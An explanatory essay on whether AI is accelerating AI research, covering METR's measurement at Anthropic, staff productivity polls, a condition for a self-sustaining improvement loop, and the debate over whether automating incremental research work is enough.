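AI companies can directly measure a final product, the rate at which their models improve. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

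The estimate has risen quickly. In July, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. By thezvi's account, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. After METR's report in November, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Part of the change comes from better data, because METR could include unreleased Anthropic models.

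If the index rises 1.9 times as fast as before, research may have sped up by more than that. Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year, and that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms would then have accounted for 42% of the index's old rate of growth. Since compute growth did not accelerate, algorithmic progress would have had to become about 3.1 times as fast to make the index rise 1.9 times as fast.

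Even that is far below what staff estimated in informal polls. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be overestimating, as people did in earlier studies. They also answered about the newest model, while the index covers a full year. Research may also need compute, review and other inputs that did not become 12 times as plentiful, which would produce such a gap.

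METR's number also has weaknesses. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report some disagreement within METR's team.

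### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback loop would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than one:

- the return to research, meaning the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort
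- the growth in research effort that comes from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points that come from more efficient algorithms

They set the first at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, past data imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. So the loop sustains itself only if 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, or roughly 15% per point.

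The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had little proven effect on engineers' productivity. If output had quadrupled over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point would have added about 9%. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by a little under 50%, which is not enough to produce another doubling. Each round of improvement would be smaller than the last, and the process would die out without continued contributions from people or compute.

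Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it covers only people's productivity, while research effort also includes compute. But the gain per point has probably been rising. In the October polls at Anthropic, staff reported about twice the productivity they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. That doubling would meet the condition if fewer than 4.5 points separate the two models and research effort rose as much as people's estimates of their own productivity.

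Meeting the condition once would not guarantee a lasting acceleration either. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient would cut the total cost by just under half, and improving it further would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. In line with the verifier's rule, they expect AI to help more with making models run faster than with designing a new architecture. Efficiency gains may also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, an agent can at most double its speed.

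### Whether incremental work is enough

The largest disagreement is about the part of research that AI does badly. Anthropic accepts that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. But it argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay, argues in his newsletter that even fairly uncreative AI systems could therefore improve themselves, though more slowly than if they had novel insights.

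AI as Normal Technology expects faster progress on narrow tasks such as efficiency, but doesn't expect better scores on verifiable tasks to lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. Its writers also ran the shadow evaluations, in which agents handled the engineering but not the open-ended judgement. The paper also expects bottlenecks that nobody has noticed yet because they haven't held anything up. For instance, few people realised how much high-quality training environments for reinforcement learning would matter until developers needed them.

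The share of past progress that was incremental isn't enough to show how much automating incremental work would speed up research, because that work may depend on breakthroughs. Suppose incremental work makes training three times as efficient each year, and a breakthrough every five years adds a further factor of ten. Incremental work then provides about 70% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. If AI makes incremental work five times as fast and breakthroughs keep arriving at the old rate, overall progress becomes 3.8 times as fast, but only if the incremental work doesn't depend on the breakthroughs.

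But perhaps each breakthrough makes only a limited number of incremental improvements possible, and people used to take the full five years to find them. AI would then find them all in one year and find little more in the next four. In the long run, progress would be no faster than before. Whether Anthropic and Clark or their critics are right therefore depends on whether incremental improvements run out before the next breakthrough.

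The evidence on diminishing returns is mixed. According to thezvi, METR saw no strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. But Cunningham and colleagues write that many people have observed agents' contributions to optimising algorithms level off quickly, which fits the small gains late in the NanoGPT speedrun. AI also hadn't mastered all the incremental work when Clark wrote. On PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small language models, the best systems in April, now several generations old, scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for models tuned by human researchers.

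In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Daniel Paleka argues that it is a mistake to forecast progress by asking when AI will carry out whole projects alone. Developers don't yet know how to train a model to have good ideas, but they can train it to turn instructions into code, run experiments, find bugs, spot anomalies in data and report when something goes wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and companies can collect examples of them from their own staff.

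Paleka thinks automating tasks speeds up research by shortening the researcher's feedback loop. Suppose a fault ruins the training runs in the reversed-digits project on a Friday evening, and the researcher wouldn't discover it until Monday. An agent that detects the fault within minutes saves the weekend, even if it can't judge whether reversed digits were worth studying.

METR's findings at Anthropic support him. Progress roughly doubled while people remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But the findings don't refute AI as Normal Technology, because METR's index consists of the verifiable tasks on which both sides expected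 AI to improve rapidly.

Paleka's title goes a little too far, since being bad at research does limit how much acceleration is possible. If people have to do 10% of every project, better assistants can take a laboratory from 5.3 times its old speed towards ten times. To go beyond that, the laboratory would need more people, or AI that could do some of that 10%.
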